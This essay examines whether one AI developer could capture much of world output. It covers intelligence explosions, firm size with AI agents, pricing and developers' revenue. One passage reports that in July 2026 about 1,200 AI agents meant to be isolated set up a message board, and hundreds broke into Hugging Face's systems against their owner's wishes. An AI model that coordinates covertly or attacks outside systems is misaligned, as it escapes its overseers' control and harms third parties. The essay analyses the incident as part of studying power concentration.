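All this evidence comes from a period when the leading developers progressed at similar speeds. Korinek and Vipra describe how an "intelligence feedback loop" could change this. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' can use them to build the next version faster. If progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly, its lead grows with every version. If a model could improve itself without human help, the loop could become a software intelligence explosion and leave one company with a large monopoly.

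The loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips, because a company can't instantly get more. Suppose AI does all the company's research. When the company doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers then look for further improvements, which are harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses r for the returns to research, which is λ/φ in the growth models. Doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is more than 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress could become extremely rapid, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

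For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If r is 2, the next three doublings take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the software would have to reach its limits in less than two years. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. They think slow experiments and training runs need not prevent it, because better algorithms have made both more efficient, so training runs could keep getting shorter.

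*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson's summary of a follow-up paper, gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from both better software and more chips. In an explosion, better software alone would have to produce all of that progress.

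The summary presents these numbers as guesses, and the data on r are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1. Research effort is hard to measure because counting papers misses ideas that came from other fields, and counting one company's staff and chips misses what outsiders contributed. The historical data also come from a period when compute was growing several-fold a year. If many of the software improvements in that period depended on ever larger experiments, a company with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly than the data suggest.

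### What Google reported in late 2026

Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts of its own research within two months. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It said AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*.

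On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that using AI systems to help improve AI had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these systems helped to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but they were variants that traded speed against depth, so the pace of releases is weak evidence of how quickly the best model was improving.

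Both accounts could be true. If AI did half the research instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research as a whole would go only twice as fast. If much of the remaining time was spent waiting for training runs, the overall gain could be too small to notice, even though AI had transformed many researchers' jobs. The October finding is more relevant here, because a runaway lead requires the whole process to accelerate. But it is only one company's assessment at one time, and the November interview gives some reason to expect the next assessment to find more acceleration.

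### What a few months' lead is worth

The value of a lead in time depends on the pace of progress, as Kokotajlo argued. At the rates above, training compute grows about fourfold each year and training software becomes nearly three times as efficient, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows about 12-fold.

The table shows what a four-month lead would be worth if the follower repeated the leader's progress four months later. The last column uses the illustrative power law from earlier, in which performance is proportional to compute to the power 0.1.

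| Pace of progress | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Leader's advantage in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 2.3-fold | 9% |
| Three years' progress in one | 12-fold | 28% |
| Ten years' progress in one | about 4,000-fold | 130% |

At the recent pace, a follower with a million H100-equivalents would need 2.3 million to catch up. In the second case it would need 12 million, three quarters of all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In the third it would need about 4 billion. So in a large software explosion, no follower could make up for a four-month lag by buying chips.

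The last column makes the leader's position look less secure. If the power law continued to hold, even a 12-fold advantage would give only a modestly better model, and many customers might be content with a cheaper one. The leader would gain most in work where a slightly better model decides the outcome, such as long tasks that one mistake can ruin, or AI research itself.

### Keeping the best model in-house

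Goldstein and Salib's argument is about models that companies sell. Once a model is on sale, competitors can study what it does, train their own models on its answers and undercut its price. They can't do any of this with a model that its developer uses only internally. The leading developers already have stronger models than the ones they have released.

The gap that Epoch AI measures therefore understates how far followers are behind. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and open-weight developers match it four months after that. They are then ten months behind what the developer can use internally. At the recent pace, a ten-month lag means an eightfold disadvantage in effective compute, compared with 2.3-fold for four months. Customers would not see this disadvantage, since prices could keep falling and free models could keep matching the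 products on sale while the gap in research capability grew.

Developers also publish less than they used to. Korinek and Vipra note that before ChatGPT, most developers shared their findings about model designs quite freely, and that competition ended this. A follower that can't see the leader's model or method has to work out both for itself, so waiting six months would save it little more than the 40% that comes from cheaper training.

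A developer that withholds its best model gives up revenue it needs to pay for compute, and risks a competitor releasing something better in the meantime. But it can keep most of its revenue by selling an older or smaller model while its own researchers use the best one. It can also give selected customers early access, as OpenAI did when it let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before its release. When chips are scarce, the developer may even benefit from withholding the model, because chips that serve customers can't be used for research.

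Secrecy does much less to hold back competitors already at the frontier. They develop their own methods, have strong internal models and hire one another's staff. A developer could become a monopolist only if its internal models accelerated its research more, or sooner, than its rivals' models accelerated theirs.

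## Whether AI removes the limits on the size of a firm

A company with the best model and the most chips would still have to organise all that AI labour. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. His answer, as *coasean economics of agent swarms* summarises it, was that a firm grows until doing one more task itself would cost more than buying it on the market. AI could lower the cost of coordinating work inside firms, which should make them larger, but it could also lower the cost of dealings between firms, which should make them smaller.

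### Why large organisations work badly

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give the example of a team that builds a software product. Two people can keep the whole design in their heads. If the team grows to twenty, its members spend more time in meetings, misunderstand what colleagues tell them, and start to pursue their own subteam's goals. These problems arise because human attention is limited, much of what people know is hard to put into words, and employees have their own careers to think about.

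Another reason is that much useful knowledge, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, is local and soon out of date. Headquarters can't collect it all in time to use it, so the person on the spot has to decide. Friedrich Hayek made this argument in 1945 against central planning of whole economies, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply it to companies in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*.

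Copies of an AI model might avoid several of these limits. They share the same trained parameters, can pass each other an entire codebase or line of reasoning without summarising it, and can all work towards the same objective.

### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, model firms whose workers can be people, copies of an AI, or both. They call skill at productive tasks "competence". "Coordination" is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. In their worked example:

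Output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

Here m is the number of workers, L is the firm's competence and y is its workers' average coordination. The constant φ, set at 1.75, measures how much they gain from dividing up the work. This gain is large at first and then levels off. If y is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is therefore highest at a particular size:

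m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

When coordination is 0.75, the best firm size is six coders. Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 if each works alone. If six more coders arrived, two firms of six would produce more than one firm of twelve, where output would fall to 4.8 units each.

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size. If every worker became ten times as competent, the firm would produce ten times as much, but its best size would stay the same. Better coordination does raise the best size:

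| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per worker in a firm of one million, compared with the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 93% lower |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 23% lower |
| 0.99 | 174 | 7% lower |
| 1 or more | no limit | larger firms always do better |

These numbers are only illustrative, since many real companies employ far more than 174 people. But the last column, which follows from the same formula, suggests that very large firms could be viable before coordination reaches 1. At 0.99, a firm with a million agents loses only 7% of its output per agent. If everyone had the same AI, smaller rivals could use that difference to undercut the large firm. If the large firm's model were 10% more competent than theirs, however, it could run a million copies and still have lower costs.

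Human staff can hold back a firm's growth. If AI's coordination were 1.04 and people's were 0.75, the firm's average would pass 1 only once AI made up more than 86% of the workforce. Imas and colleagues show that the shift to AI can reinforce itself. Once AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm has reason to use more AI and fewer people, which raises its average coordination and lets it grow further.

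### When one giant firm appears

Imas and colleagues distinguish four levels of AI and work out what kind of firm would supply a market with practically unlimited demand:

| Regime | Skill at tasks | Coordination | AI firms in the large market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | at least the human average, but not above the best human at every task | at least the human average, but below 1 | about seven copies each |
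| Supercompetent AI | above every human | no higher than 1 | about seven copies each |
| Supercooperative AI | not above the best human at every task | above 1 | one giant firm |
| Artificial superintelligence | above every human | above 1 and above every human | one giant firm |

AI might not produce a giant firm even if it outperformed every human at every task, but AI with more modest skills could produce one if it coordinated well enough.

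The example also has a niche market, where the price falls as sales rise and reaches zero at 200 units. No giant firm appears there, even with superintelligence, because 200 units satisfy every customer. A firm whose costs fall with size can undercut its rivals only by becoming much larger than they are, and this market is too small for that. Human specialists therefore keep jobs in all four regimes, either in the niche market or, in the first regime, in the large one.

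In a large market, a firm can keep growing. Suppose its output rises with the number of agents to the power 1.1. Doubling output then raises costs by only 88%, so one firm can always undercut two firms half its size. As demand grows, almost all output comes from firms nearly as large as the market. If the exponent is below 1, a growing market instead adds more small firms, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero.

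Once coordination is well above 1, further improvements can reduce the number of agents in the giant firm without the firm losing any of its market, because fewer agents can make everything that customers want.

### From one industry to the world economy

The giant firm in this model dominates one industry. To control half of world output, it would have to dominate a great many more. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives some reasons AI might help a firm do this. Coordination could become so easy that one company could maintain the abilities needed in many markets. Agents also keep improving as they gather data, and a firm can copy whatever one agent learns to all the others. These arguments explain why conglomerates might grow, but not how large they would get.

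Firms in the model of Imas and colleagues also break even, because anyone can rent the same AI at the same price and a newcomer could replace the whole industry if the giant charged more than its costs. Size therefore brings no profit. A firm that employed no people, rented all its AI and broke even would pay its entire revenue to its AI suppliers, so its value added would be zero however large its sales. To have a large share of world output, the giant would need its own chips or some other advantage that rivals couldn't rent.

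The model also assumes that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a constant price. That may be reasonable for a small industry, but a firm approaching half of world output would probably need a large fraction of the world's compute, and its demand would drive up the price.

Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. They think regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop a real firm from growing without limit.

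### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a single number. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine one part of it, the knowledge that headquarters lacks. In their model of a business such as a café chain, either headquarters or the local managers could own the cafés. Central ownership helps when the cafés' decisions affect one another. But managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they would still benefit from that knowledge if they fell out with headquarters.

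Suppose that directing the cafés jointly multiplies the value of extra effort by λ, and that a manager working without headquarters could realise a fraction α of the value of that effort. With two managers, central ownership is sure to be better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could realise a fifth of the value on their own, joint direction would have to increase the value of effort by more than 60% to meet this condition. Central ownership might still be better below that point, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

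All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, local ownership is better, as Hayek argued. AI weakens that argument by turning more local knowledge into data that a company can copy. It can learn from transcripts of experienced employees at work, or find patterns in sales that no person would notice. Walmart's headquarters has detailed sales data from its shops, and may now know more about customers' habits than a local shopkeeper.

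Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. If it can handle only K of its N sites, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that could handle only 20 of them would need a λ above 6. If AI let it handle all 100, a λ above 1.2 would be enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to direct when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of the retail sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The equivalent share across American private industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that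 invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Most of this evidence predates modern AI, and other changes could have contributed to the trend. It also concerns shares of American industries. Decades of better information technology have not brought any firm to even 1% of world output.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that would favour local control. People may remain better at reading faces, or at handling rare situations for which there is little data. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must make many decisions itself. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop companies from pooling data, and the public may insist on human judges and pilots. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to affect a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

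Some of these conditions limit central decision-making but not the size of a firm. A rover that makes its own decisions still belongs to the space agency that sent it, and a company could similarly own millions of AI systems that act locally. Competition law is a more direct obstacle because it can stop one company from owning them all.

### How well AI agents coordinate now

Current AI seems to be far below the threshold for a giant firm. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by Toby Ord in which using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as letting a single agent process three to five times as many tokens.

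Imas and colleagues report Ord's result as an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, where a value above 1 would favour a giant firm. In their example, this exponent equals y when a firm is large. Putting Ord's figures into the formula for the best size gives a firm of two to five agents.

But this comparison leaves out speed, which Ord considers the main reason to use a swarm. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, but because they worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. A company racing its competitors might be willing to pay double to finish sooner.

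OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used about 130 billion tokens, according to 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report on an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. In that interview, published as *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown said that agents could divide up work and check one another's results without instructions, but lost effort to communication and duplication. He attributed at most 10% of the solution to the use of many agents, and most of it to the strength of the underlying model.

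If Ord's exponents held for a swarm that large, one agent would have needed between ten months and five years to do the same work, and the swarm would have used roughly 20 to 120 times as many tokens. That would be a very expensive way to run an ordinary business, but it could be worthwhile when being first matters a great deal.

Experiments with weaker models suggest one reason for the waste. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave the same questions to teams of up to 30 agents. In the debate condition, the agents answered separately, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated how many independent agents each team was worth:

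Effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ measures how strongly their answers agree. If ρ stays at 0.5, even an infinitely large team is equivalent to only two independent agents. In the main experiments, which used copies of a small open-weight model, the effective size of debating teams levelled off at about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. Seeing each other's answers made the agents conform. On the mathematics problems, 30 agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing their teammates' answers were equivalent to about six independent agents.

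The experiments point to a drawback of using identical copies, although small models that all answer the same question are a poor guide to frontier agents with different jobs. The shared parameters that help copies understand one another also lead them to give the same wrong answers. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing different models reduced this problem. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found that mixed teams could grow larger before extra agents stopped helping, though mixed teams had diminishing returns too. A firm that used only its own model would give up the benefit of mixing models.

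Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents pass work from one to the next and found that the best number of agents depended on the task. Li attributes the losses in larger teams to coordination itself, not only to the difficulty of following a long conversation. This resembles the human problem that Imas and colleagues describe, though the agents all used the same model.

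Agents are getting better at organising themselves. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, but the models in those tests are now old. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected people to spend a long time learning how to design organisations of agents, but had concluded by October 2026 that AI could learn to organise the work itself. This is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show whether output now rises faster than the number of agents.

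A company needs more from its AI agents than the ability to cooperate, as an incident at OpenAI shows. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how OpenAI was grading them and neglected their assigned tasks. But *coasean economics of agent swarms* treats the same incident as evidence of unusually coherent teamwork, with some agents emerging as leaders.

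These readings are compatible. The agents coordinated well enough to attack another company, but against their owner's wishes. Better coordination of this kind would not help a firm grow, because it would bring back the old problem of employees who pursue their own goals, but with thousands of them possibly pursuing the same one.

### When dealing with other firms gets cheaper

AI could also make it easier for firms to stay small. Peyman Shahidi and other economists, cited by Imas and colleagues, suggest that AI agents might bring about a "Coasean singularity" by removing the costs of finding trading partners and agreeing on contracts. If a company could find a reliable supplier and settle terms in seconds, it would have less reason to do the work itself. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts the rise of the "scalable boutique" and argues that the best structure for a firm also depends on how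 quickly knowledge goes out of date.

Some early data point towards smaller firms. Imas and colleagues cite research which found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people and have fewer layers of management than other start-ups founded at the same time. In another study, individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it.

However, the number of employees may soon be a poor measure of a firm's size. A company with one employee and a million AI agents would look tiny in employment statistics even if it supplied an entire industry. Imas and colleagues therefore want researchers to count rented AI as well as staff. Start-ups with few employees show that AI can replace some workers, but not that production is moving to smaller firms.

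*Coasean economics of agent swarms* argues that large firms will gain more than small ones even if both kinds of cost fall. A large company can combine what its agents learn in different departments, for example by averaging the parameters of separately trained copies. Privacy and security concerns would stop separate companies from doing this with each other. Some investors are already buying many companies to pool their data and train agents on it.

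But the same essay predicts that the main winners will be large existing companies, because they own the records that agents could learn from. They have good reason to keep those records from AI developers. According to the essay, most large companies avoided Anthropic's Fable model, even though it was more capable, because Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days. If companies guard their data this carefully, firms in many industries might grow larger, but a single firm would find it harder to spread across all of them.

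An AI developer could still become very large in an economy of small firms. Cheap contracts might allow millions of independent businesses to rent most of their labour from that one developer. Its share of world output would then depend on how much it could charge them.

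## How much of the value an AI supplier could keep

Customers can pay far less for AI than it is worth to them. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year, and an AI that costs $2,000 a year to run could do the same work. Using the AI creates $48,000 of value a year. If the supplier rents it out for $5,000 a year, the supplier keeps $3,000 of that value. The other $45,000 goes to the firm, or to the firm's own customers if competition forces it to cut prices.

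Historically, innovators have kept very little. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, found that they captured only a minuscule fraction of the benefits of new technology in the American economy. A 2004 version of the study put it at about 2.2% for businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can cut its price by the full saving, which gives buyers the whole gain, or by less, which gives it extra profit. From data on productivity, prices and profits, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and judged that this advantage faded by about 20% a year as others caught up. Society keeps benefiting after the innovator's profit has gone, so the innovator's share of the total is lower than 7%. If we discount future benefits by 9% a year, for example, it comes to:

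7% × 9 / (9 + 20) = 2.2%

An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would profit only until others learned the recipe and gold became as cheap as lead.

If AI raised world output tenfold and one supplier kept 2.2% of the increase, that supplier would have 2% of the new total. To have half, it would need to keep 56% of the increase, or all of it if AI only doubled world output. It could reach half with a smaller share of the increase if it also took over income that people already earn, such as the bookkeeper's salary. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over all kinds of innovation, including many that were easy to copy, so it does not rule out a much larger share for a technology that nobody else could match.

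### What limits the price

If the bookkeeper's employer could choose only between one supplier's AI and a human, the supplier could charge just under $50,000 and keep nearly all the value. But suppose a rival's AI could do the same work and cost $10,000 to run. The supplier could then charge no more than about $10,000 and would keep at most $8,000, or 17% of the value. If the rival's AI also cost only $2,000 to run, competition would push the price down to about that level. A supplier's profit therefore depends on how much better its AI is than the next best option, however valuable the work is.

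Even a monopolist could not charge today's wages for long. If AI displaced millions of bookkeepers, some of them would offer to work for $20,000, and the monopolist would have to charge less than that. It would also lose sales as it raised its price. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by ε%, and ε is more than 1, its most profitable price is:

Price = running cost × ε / (ε − 1)

If ε is 3, the monopolist charges 1.5 times its running cost and keeps a third of its revenue as margin. If ε is 1.5, it charges three times its running cost and keeps two thirds.

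Today's AI developers are far from having this kind of power. Anthropic cut some prices in 2026 and estimated that the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to an impressive rival from OpenAI.

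*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI could let a few actors capture much more of the value of knowledge. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Profits then go to whoever can keep information secret or has enough capital to exploit it on a large scale. AI makes it easier to extract value from public information, so the people who produced it would earn even less. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", one actor might end up with most of the economic power.

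This argument comes without an estimate of how large the effect could be. It also applies to AI suppliers, because a trained model is information too, and rivals can imitate it unless its developer keeps it in-house.

### Selling AI or competing with its users

AI developers mostly charge every customer the same price per token, whether the tokens go into a student's essay or a billion-dollar merger. Customers who get more value from the AI than they pay for keep the difference. One way for a supplier to collect some of that difference is to compete with the customers who profit most. For example, instead of renting AI to bookkeeping firms, it could use the AI to sell bookkeeping. It would gain nothing by doing this if it could charge each customer exactly what the AI was worth to that customer, because it would already be collecting all the value.

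An AI supplier that competes with its customers risks losing them. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its models on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a supplier had the only good model, its customers would not have these alternatives. It could refuse to sell to them and take over their markets, but in most industries it would need more than AI, such as aeroplanes and landing slots to replace an airline.

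### Who gets the money today

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. They show how much of a leading developer's revenue goes to its suppliers. The table combines figures from Sacra, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first quarter's costs and operating result are calculated by subtraction.

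| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure costs | Costs per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

These costs include compute for both research and serving customers. They rose in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Demand for its models was growing, but chips were scarce, so chip owners received much of the extra revenue.

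Anthropic also takes more of the risk than its suppliers or customers. It has committed to pay $900.9 billion in the coming years, nearly all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). When it first filed, it could not cancel about 70% of its main compute contracts, by value. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, they had contracted to buy only another $13.8 billion of its services.

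Cloud owners pass much of what they receive on to chipmakers. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, so equipment accounted for at most about 46 of the 58 cents that Anthropic spent on compute per dollar of revenue. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue it kept after paying to have its products made, was about 75%. If Nvidia supplied all the equipment at that margin, its gross profit would be up to 35 cents of each dollar that Anthropic's customers spent. The real figure is lower, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

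Across the industry, chipmakers receive far more than AI developers do. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that users pay nearly $200 billion a year for generative AI. Capital spending on AI is about five times that. Epoch AI notes that this spending takes up most of the largest cloud owners' operating profits. Some of the chips run other kinds of AI, and all of them should keep generating revenue for years, but so far cloud owners and investors have been paying chipmakers in the expectation of revenue that may not arrive.

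Users probably keep a lot of the value, although nobody knows how much. Each user keeps the difference between what they would pay and what they do pay. OpenAI's entire revenue comes to less than a dollar a week for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

### Extrapolating the developers' revenue

Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together that is about $131 billion, or 0.1% of world output. The combined figure tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025 (calculated by You and Bye). It has more than quadrupled again in 2026, from $30 billion.

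The table shows how long the two companies' combined revenue would take to reach different fractions of world output if world output grew 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of revenue | Comparable to | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | both companies in 2025 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | both companies in 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.4-fold | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 7.3 years |
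| 1.3-fold | a mature technology company | 10 years | 20 years | 27 years |

You and Bye make a similar calculation and call it very naive. They point out that the growth in 2026 may be a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough for widespread use. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, then only threefold the next year. But they also think revenue could grow a great deal without better models, as more people start to use the existing ones. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion in 2027 and progress then stopped, You and Bye would still expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, equal to a little under 1% of world output.

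Revenue growth already shows signs of slowing. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Its annualised revenue was also about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company has warned investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

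The extrapolation also treats two competitors as one actor and counts revenue as value added. After paying for compute, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left in the third quarter, so its value added was at most about $28 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output. If growth were threefold a year, starting from that figure would delay the dates in the table by less than a year and a half. The growth rate matters much more, and threefold growth would be hard to sustain. Ten per cent of world output is about a fifth of what the world now pays workers, so AI would have to take over a large part of the world's work to earn that much at current wages.

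### What happens when machines run short

If AI could do all that work, its suppliers' income would depend on what else production needed. AI bookkeeping needs little besides computers, but AI construction also needs cranes, energy and land. As AI labour becomes abundant, customers may spend most of their money on the things that remain scarce.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to machines. If σ is 0.5, firms use only about 5% more AI per machine, so they spend less on AI than before. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more and spend more on it. A standard production function expresses this as:

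Output = (½ K^θ + ½ S^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is physical capital and S is AI labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × S). If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then:

AI's income / capital's income = (S/K)^θ

In the table, K stays at 1 while S grows from 1. Output also starts at 1, and AI labour initially earns half of it.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the AI labour | AI's share | Output with 100 times the AI labour | AI's share |
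|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9% | 2.0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 76% | 30 | 91% |

When σ is 0.5, output can never more than double, because there are too few machines for all the AI to work with. AI suppliers' combined income also falls in absolute terms, to a third of its starting level when there is ten times as much AI labour.

A monopolist could avoid this by restricting the supply of AI labour. In the same example, it would triple its income by leaving nine tenths of its AI labour idle, which would also bring its share back to half. But total output would be 45% lower than it could be, and the plan would fail if a rival supplied the labour that the monopolist withheld. If σ were 2, the monopolist would have no reason to do this, because every increase in AI labour would raise its income.

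In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a production function of this kind and assume that σ is below 1. They call AI "transformative" if machines running it can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, AI's share of income may rise steeply at first as it replaces human cognitive work. But physical capital then becomes the bottleneck, and capital's share approaches 100% while the shares of AI and human labour fall towards zero.

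Growiec and colleagues don't estimate how high AI's share would rise. To illustrate, suppose σ is 0.5, human labour and capital each start with half of income, AI can replace people completely, and the amounts of human labour and capital stay fixed.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI's share of income | Human labour's share | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
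| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |

AI's share peaks at about 17%. The peak would be higher if σ were closer to 1, but AI could not reach half of income in this example with any σ below 1, because human and AI labour together start with half and their combined share shrinks as AI makes labour more abundant. To get half of world output, an AI supplier would have to restrict supply or own much of the physical capital as well.

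Growiec and colleagues count chips and robots as physical capital, so "AI" in their model means only the software. A developer that rents its chips would earn a shrinking share of income as capital became the bottleneck, while one that owns them would keep earning from the hardware. They also expect AI's share to rise less if AI can't operate much of the existing machinery. If people still had to do some essential tasks, AI's share would again rise and then fall towards zero, but human labour would keep a substantial share. People good at those tasks could earn much more than they do now.

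These results depend on σ being below 1, which nobody can yet check for an AI that does all cognitive work. They also leave out monopoly pricing, because Growiec and colleagues assume that each input's income roughly follows its contribution to output. AI's share falls to zero only if AI labour keeps growing faster than physical capital, but Growiec and colleagues say the two would grow at the same rate in the long run. AI's share would then stop falling before it reached zero, and the sooner physical capital began growing as fast as AI labour, the more of its share AI would keep.

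## Whether one actor could build or buy most of the world's physical capital

Even a monopoly on AI labour might not bring in half of world output, because a shortage of machines would limit what that labour could earn. The monopolist would have a much better chance if it also acquired most of the world's physical capital, such as factories, vehicles, power stations and buildings.

### One company against $400 trillion

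In an appendix to Forethought's essay, Tom Davidson describes how a single company might do this. The company would first gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else, then using its lead to attract investors and buy most of the world's compute. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. By then, AI would do far more cognitive work than people do, so the company would control nearly all of it.

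The monopoly might last only months or a few years. Before it ends, the company has to own more physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world GDP. Even $1 trillion a year would not buy enough, so the company would have to build factories and robots that make more factories and robots. If it started with $1 trillion of them and doubled its stock every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

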